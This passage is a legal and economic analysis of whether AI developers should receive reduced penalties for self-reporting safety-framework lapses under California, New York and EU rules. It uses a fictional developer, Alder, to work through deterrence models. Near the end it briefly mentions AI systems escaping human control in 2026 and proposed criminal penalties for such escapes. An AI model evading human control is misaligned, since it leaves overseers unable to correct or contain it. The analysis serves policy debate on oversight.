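In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) says it "may" treat commitments "implemented in line with" an adequate code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. Article 101 refers to commitments "made", while the guidelines refer to commitments the provider has carried out. A signatory that skipped a promised evaluation can therefore hardly ask for credit for that commitment, but it could ask for credit for those it kept, such as its commitments on cybersecurity.

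Signatories to the EU Code of Practice can get indirect credit for self-reporting. A signatory that records its own deviations and reports serious incidents, as the Code requires, has carried out those commitments. Under the guidelines, the Commission may count that in the company's favour when fining it for something else. A company that hasn't signed the Code and reports the same facts would have to rely on proportionality.

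The European Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, but they may still constrain it. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its published rules on fines without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. If the Commission ignored a signatory's record under the Code, the signatory could cite the judgment to demand an explanation. The guidelines' use of the word "may" would still leave the Commission considerable discretion.

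### The first year, and what the Commission expects now

The European Commission promises to presume good faith in the first year, and says in its FAQ that it will be "ready to collaborate" with a provider that doesn't meet every commitment "right away". This describes how officials will approach a provider, but the Commission doesn't promise any particular reduction in a fine.

In its guidelines, the Commission asked providers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. A provider that did this in 2025 has a dated record of its openness, which it could use to argue for a small fine later. But if the provider gave a date for completing its evaluations and missed it, the Commission could use the same record as evidence that the provider knew what it had to do.

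The Commission says it "expects proactive reporting" from providers of the most advanced models, whether or not they have signed the Code, so it may not see much reason to reward such reports. The guidelines mention credit only for commitments under a code, not for proactive reporting in general.

The regulation on the Commission's procedure contains no leniency programme or discount for cooperation. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A full report does make a favourable decision more secure, because the Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information, according to the European Commission's text. But if a report leads to a structured dialogue, the invitation to that dialogue restarts the five-year limit for imposing a fine, which gives the Commission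 more time to act.

### Declining to sue, settling and asking for less

A developer can argue in court for credit written into a statute, even if the regulator disagrees, but the regulator decides how to use its own discretion. California's Attorney General can decide not to sue over an admitted deviation, send a warning, settle, or ask the court for $50,000 instead of $1 million. If he decides not to sue, the developer no longer risks SB 53's penalty.

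Instead of suing, New York's Attorney General can accept an "assurance of discontinuance" under section 63(15) of the state's Executive Law, in which a company promises to stop a practice. If the company later breaks that promise, the breach is prima facie proof that it violated the underlying law. A developer that reported a late test might be glad to accept these terms, but it would then have a second binding promise about its tests, in addition to the one in its framework.

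The Commission also has discretion, because Article 101 says it "may" impose a fine. A provider in the EU has somewhat more protection against harsh use of that discretion than a developer in California. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, and the Court of Justice can reduce the fine if it thinks the Commission gave too little weight to the provider's cooperation. A developer in California can ask the judge for a smaller penalty, but generally can't challenge the Attorney General's decision to sue.

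A developer can't count on this discretion. California sued OpenAI even though the company had published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack. A developer that wants certainty needs a written agreement that identifies the deviation and the claims the state gives up. Friendly conversations with the Attorney General's staff would not normally prevent a lawsuit.

### How other regimes reward self-reporting

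Regulators in other fields have put their terms in writing. The table sets out four of the best-known examples.

| Regime | What a company can get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), audit policy of 2000 | No penalty based on the gravity of the violation, or 75% off if it meets every condition except systematic discovery | Discover the violation voluntarily through an audit or compliance system; disclose it in writing within 21 days, before the agency or someone else finds it; correct it within 60 days; prevent a recurrence; cooperate |
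| US Justice Department, Criminal Division policy as revised in May 2025 | No prosecution, or 75% off the lowest fine in the sentencing range if it narrowly misses the conditions | Disclose reasonably promptly, before an imminent threat of exposure, and without already having a duty to do so; cooperate fully; repair the problem; give up any profits |
| European Commission, cartel leniency notice of 2006 | No fine for the first company to report; up to 50% off for those that follow | Provide evidence the Commission needs; cooperate fully; normally leave the cartel at once; keep the application secret |
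| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 83(2) | A lower fine, with no set percentage | The authority weighs whether the company notified the infringement, how far it cooperated and what it did to limit the damage |

The EPA's policy is the closest match for a missed safety test, because it covers a single company that breaks a technical rule and can correct the violation. It excludes violations that cause serious actual harm and normally excludes those repeated at the same site within three years. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

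Alder, the fictional developer, would not have met these conditions. Its cyber evaluation was due on 15 July 2027. If its testing team knew on 16 July that it had missed the deadline, a 21-day limit for disclosure would have expired on 6 August and a 60-day limit for repair on 14 September. Alder finished the evaluation on 16 September and disclosed the delay afterwards, in its next system card. If it had written to the Attorney General in July and finished the evaluation a few days sooner, an EPA-style rule could have reduced a $1 million penalty to nothing. If it had done both but had noticed the missed evaluation by chance instead of through a compliance system, the rule would have reduced the penalty to $250,000.

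The other regimes are less comparable. The Justice Department's policy covers crimes, and breaching a framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act isn't a crime. Cartel leniency works partly because each member fears that another will report the cartel first. A developer that breaches its own framework has no accomplice who could report it, though it may worry that an employee will.

Article 83(2) of the GDPR is much closer to the AI Act, since its wording on notification is almost identical to that of the Act's Article 99(7). Article 83(2) has no formula for reducing a fine, but some decisions show the scale of the reduction. When the UK's data protection regulator fined British Airways in 2020 over a hack of its customers' data, it started at £30 million and took off 20% for factors that included the airline's prompt notification and cooperation. It then reduced the fine to £20 million because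 of the pandemic.

These regimes generally give less credit when the law already required the company to report. The EPA excludes violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring, and the Justice Department excludes disclosures that the company already had a duty to make. The 2023 guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection authorities, treat a compulsory breach notification as neutral. On that approach, a signatory of the EU Code would get little credit for filing a serious incident report on time. A developer that voluntarily told California about a late test would have a better claim to credit, because SB 53 contains no general duty to report one.

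Each policy also gives credit for telling the authority, so a blog post may not be enough. Article 99(7) is a little more flexible, because it covers how the infringement became known as well as whether the company reported it. Under any of these rules, a developer that planned to publish an admission could protect its chance of credit by sending the regulator the same facts first.

Enforcement agencies can create such a policy without legislation. The EPA and the Justice Department wrote theirs as statements of how they would use their discretion, and a company can't enforce either one in court. The cartel notice is firmer, because the Commission accepts that companies may rely on it. California's Attorney General, New York's Attorney General and the Commission could each publish similar terms for safety frameworks. But none of them could bind the others, so a developer that reported a deviation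 to California could still face a penalty in New York or a fine in Europe.

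## Would penalising admitted deviations discourage admissions?

Penalising admitted deviations would probably discourage some admissions, mainly of lapses that a regulator would be unlikely to discover otherwise. A smaller penalty for developers that come forward could offset this without reducing the average penalty per lapse. But SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is so small for these companies that they probably worry more about an admission's other possible consequences, such as a court order or an EU fine.

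### The standard model

In Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), a violator that reports itself always pays a fine of r. If it stays silent, the authority catches it with probability p and fines it F. A violator that cares only about its average fine will therefore report itself only if r is no more than p × F.

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, has missed one evaluation, and a court would order it to pay the full $1 million. Alder thinks California's Attorney General has a 20% chance of finding out on his own, so staying silent would cost it $200,000 on average.

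Without credit for self-reporting, admitting the deviation costs Alder $1 million, five times as much as staying silent, so Alder says nothing. If the penalty is reduced by 80% for self-reporting, admitting it costs $200,000, the same as staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell assume that a violator tells the truth when the two costs are equal, though in practice a regulator would want to offer a slightly larger reduction.

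The reduction Alder needs depends on how likely the Attorney General is to find out:

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | Smallest reduction that makes Alder report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | 95% |
| 20% | $200,000 | 80% |
| 50% | $500,000 | 50% |
| 90% | $900,000 | 10% |

Some lapses are much more likely to be discovered than others. Anyone can see that a system card came out three weeks late, but an outsider is unlikely to notice a skipped test on an unreleased model. A flat 75% penalty reduction, like the lower tier of the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, would lead companies to admit only lapses with at least a 25% chance of discovery.

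In this model, an 80% reduction does not weaken deterrence. If developers miss ten tests and admit none, the Attorney General finds two and collects $2 million. If they admit all ten at the reduced rate, he collects the same amount and learns about eight more lapses, without having to investigate any of the ten. He must still investigate companies that report nothing, because otherwise developers could avoid the penalty by staying silent. A complete waiver would weaken deterrence, because it would cut the expected penalty for missing a test from $200,000 to nothing.

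### Adding a penalty for a false statement

SB 53 separately penalises false statements about compliance, which makes concealment more expensive, but only if Alder has to make a statement. If it can lawfully stay silent, the figures above don't change.

Now suppose that Alder is about to release a model and wants to assure the public that it followed its framework. If it lies and the Attorney General finds out, it faces two penalties totalling $2 million, so lying costs $400,000 on average. An admission without a reduction still costs $1 million, so Alder would rather lie. With the 80% reduction, an admission costs $200,000, half as much as lying. A 60% reduction would now be enough for Alder to come forward, and it would need no reduction if the chance of discovery were at least 50%.

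The effect could be larger in New York from 2027. If the false statement counted as a subsequent violation, the total penalty would be $4 million and lying would cost $800,000 on average. A 20% reduction would then be enough.

If Alder has already lied, an admission exposes it to both penalties, and it will confess only if the $2 million total is cut by at least 80%. The ban on false statements therefore encourages a company to be honest at first, but gives it a reason to keep concealing the truth once it has lied. Under SB 53's good-faith exception, however, if Alder honestly and reasonably believed its earlier assurance, admitting the truth exposes it only to the penalty for the missed test.

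### What the model leaves out

In the model, the fine is the only consequence of admitting a lapse. An admission could also lead to a court order controlling how Alder tests its models, a private lawsuit, or an EU fine. If an admission adds just five percentage points to the chance of litigation that would cost Alder $50 million, the expected cost of admitting rises by $2.5 million, and Alder would stay silent even if California waived the SB 53 penalty.

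The small penalty also does little to prevent the lapse. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company breaks a rule whenever its gain exceeds the expected penalty. The smallest developer that SB 53's framework duty covers earns about $9.6 million a week. If delaying a release by a week cost it a quarter of that, skipping a test to avoid the delay would be profitable even if the state were certain to find out. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in December that AI companies are "not willing to risk falling behind".

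Ambiguous promises further lower the expected cost of silence because violations are harder to prove. Kaplow and Shavell allow for investigations that fail to establish a real violation. If the Attorney General had only an even chance, after discovering Alder's missed test, of proving that the framework required it, silence would cost Alder $100,000 on average. Alder would then need a 90% reduction in the penalty for admission to cost no more than silence.

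Companies also have reasons unrelated to fines for admitting lapses. They may expect an employee to tell a journalist, or want customers to trust their other safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons classifiers for contractors, although SB 53 did not guarantee it any credit for doing so. On the figures above, a developer unlikely to be found out should have said nothing. But nobody had paid a penalty under SB 53 by then, so Anthropic may have expected little or no penalty for the admission. Outsiders also do not know how many similar lapses other companies have not disclosed.

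Finally, a developer can't report a lapse it doesn't know about. Kaplow and Shavell give ignorance as one reason people fail to report, and no penalty discount could have persuaded Anthropic to disclose the missing classifiers before it found the problem. The law therefore also needs to give developers a reason to look for lapses.

### Evidence from environmental law and aviation

Most of the relevant research concerns the EPA's audit policy. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor. They were more likely to involve reporting failures and less likely to involve emissions. This fits the model reasonably well, because an agency that expects a document can easily notice that it hasn't arrived. A similar scheme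 for AI might produce many admissions about late reports and very few about missing safeguards.

Researchers disagree about whether enforcement makes companies more likely to report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions*, by Toffel and Jodi Short (2008), used a comprehensive data set on the audit policy and found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased self-reporting. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy and whose violations were discovered in other ways.

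The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. Regulators already knew about the violations of all 551 companies in the second group, presumably often through inspections. If inspections do encourage companies to confess, frequent inspections in that group could hide the effect. Neither study could include companies whose violations were never discovered, which are the ones a leniency policy most needs to reach.

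Regulators also have to decide how far to trust a company that admits a violation. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement resources away from companies that had reported themselves. This was mostly justified, since they also found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version of the study, however, they found strong evidence of these benefits only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with more problematic histories. An admission from a developer with repeated lapses is therefore weaker evidence that it has reformed.

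In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to those who did, and kept penalties for those who didn't. Reports rose from 15 the year before to 980 in the scheme's first year. Denmark changed several rules at once, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from leniency. The controllers were also individuals who feared for their careers, whereas an AI developer would be more concerned about its legal and commercial position.

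These studies are a better guide to which lapses companies will report than to how many they will report. The EPA regulates thousands of facilities and inspects them routinely. SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and California has no programme for inspecting them.

### The case for leniency

*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) acknowledges that much of what we know about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from voluntary reporting. If California penalised a company that published a frank account of a lapse, its lawyers would have good reason to insist on a shorter account next time, or none.

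Penalties based on admissions also fall on the wrong companies. If a developer makes precise promises, checks whether it kept them and publishes the results, the state has a nearly complete case against it. The state would have almost no evidence against a competitor that promises "appropriate" testing and never audits itself, even if the competitor's models are more dangerous. Over time, the first developer would learn to make vague promises and stop auditing itself.

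The most serious harm might happen inside the company. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe the concern behind the EPA's policy, which is that firms can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can but fear the results will be used against them. If Anthropic had expected a large penalty for any gap it found, its managers might have been slower to approve the search that found the missing classifiers, which would have left the contractors' access unfiltered for longer.

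### The case for penalties

SB 53 turned voluntary promises into legal duties. If a developer could escape the penalty just by admitting it had broken its promise, the promise would be voluntary again. A company could skip an evaluation to meet a launch date, release the model, and explain the decision in a blog post a week later. Competitors that had delayed releases to finish their tests would reasonably conclude that they had wasted their time.

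Admitting a deviation doesn't make it less dangerous. Contractors could use Anthropic's models without the classifiers for 11 months, and the company's later statements didn't change that. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that developers have repeatedly said their most advanced systems may pose catastrophic risks. A developer that takes its own warnings seriously can hardly argue that a missing safeguard is minor.

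Many admissions are also less voluntary than they seem. OpenAI announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A full penalty discount for an announcement like that would reward the company for admitting what investigators would probably have found anyway.

These objections are convincing against a complete waiver but much less so against a partial reduction. The reduced fine in Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves the expected cost of a lapse unchanged, and the state can still fine deliberate breaches more heavily than accidents. The case for leniency also has a weakness, because it assumes that developers stay quiet to avoid fines. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, an SB 53 penalty is a small part of the risk, so reducing that penalty alone would probably change few decisions.

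### Have frameworks become vaguer?

Developers who fear liability for their own promises may make fewer of them. OpenAI's documents give this prediction some support. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published after SB 53 took effect, omits the older promise to halt development of a model at the Critical level. Several of its clearest deadlines, such as the annual review and the 30 days for publishing material changes, also resemble ones in the law or the EU Code, so OpenAI takes on very little extra liability by repeating them.

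Other changes fit the prediction less well. Anthropic moved away from unconditional commitments in February 2026, but only in its voluntary policy, and it gave competition as the reason. Developers were also loosening their policies before SB 53 existed. Anthropic doubled the time between its tests in October 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI narrowed its promise to test specially fine-tuned models.

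Two companies' revisions are too few to separate the effect of SB 53 from the effects of competition and rapid technical change. A better test would be to count the specific, dated promises in every covered developer's safety framework before and after January 2026, then compare the change with any change among developers below the revenue threshold, which have no legal duty to follow a framework.

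California could also limit vagueness directly by requiring a minimum level of detail in frameworks, such as a stated testing interval for each major risk. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail as one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. A minimum would stop developers from escaping liability by deleting their deadlines. They could still choose long intervals, but the public could see and criticise them.

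### Credit for prompt disclosure

The simplest reform would be a published reduction in the penalty for developers that report a deviation to the Attorney General before he learns of it. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning suggests that the reduction should be large when the state has no evidence and small once an investigation is under way. It should not apply to deliberate false statements, because the penalty for lying gives developers one reason to tell the truth.

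The discount would be more valuable if it also covered the Attorney General's claims under the Unfair Competition Law. Otherwise a developer could save at most $1 million on each violation and still face an order to change how it tests its models. The state might reasonably want such an order after a serious lapse, so it could offer to waive only its claims for money.

### Independent verification

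If outsiders could find lapses, the state could offer a much smaller penalty reduction for admitting them. Suppose an independent evaluator raised the chance of discovering Alder's missed test from 20% to 60%. Alder would then report it in return for a 40% reduction. If the alternative were lying about its compliance, Alder would report it with no reduction, because lying would cost $1.2 million on average and an admission only $1 million. An evaluator might also find lapses that Alder didn't know about and so couldn't report, whatever the reduction.

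Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state has begun to do so. In June, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reported on two bills to set standards for independent assessments of AI systems. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September. Standards can make audits more reliable, but they raise the chance of discovering a deviation only if developers must undergo the audits.

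### The California bills of December 2026

On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would go considerably further. It would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, defined as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also expand the definition of an incident to cover escapes like those of summer 2026.

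The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan disagrees with advocates of leniency about the state's reliance on voluntary reports: "Public accountability cannot rely simply on the companies' willingness to share information." Its summary of the bill mentions no credit for self-reporting.

Compulsory reporting would affect Alder's decision in the same way as the ban on false statements. If a lapse led to a reportable incident, hiding it would be a second violation. Alder would probably still not have to report a late test that caused no incident, so the embedded evaluators would matter more for ordinary deviations. They could ask to see the results of a test on the day it was due.

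Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1, provided that legislators fix its technical problems. He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill that Senator Josh Becker presented with Attorney General Rob Bonta. It would limit the computing power that developers can use to make AI systems that improve themselves. According to White, developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and advancing their models, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Developers would find it much harder to stay silent if they had to report monthly, although the reports might not list missed framework steps.

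Another proposal could discourage candour. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the bills include criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human control. If those penalties applied to individuals, engineers who knew how an escape happened could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting criminal liability to deliberate or reckless conduct, or by protecting employees who report an escape promptly.

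### Federal proposals

In September, US Senate negotiators were discussing a different kind of duty. Companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions to keep their tools from causing harm, Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

Under a duty like that, a developer could not reduce its liability by writing a vaguer framework, because the law would set the standard. An admitted deviation would be evidence of whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, much as it is under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. A developer that missed one test but had good safeguards could admit it with less fear, since the missed test would not be a violation by itself. But the government would lose the main advantage of SB 53's rule, that a missed deadline is easy to prove.
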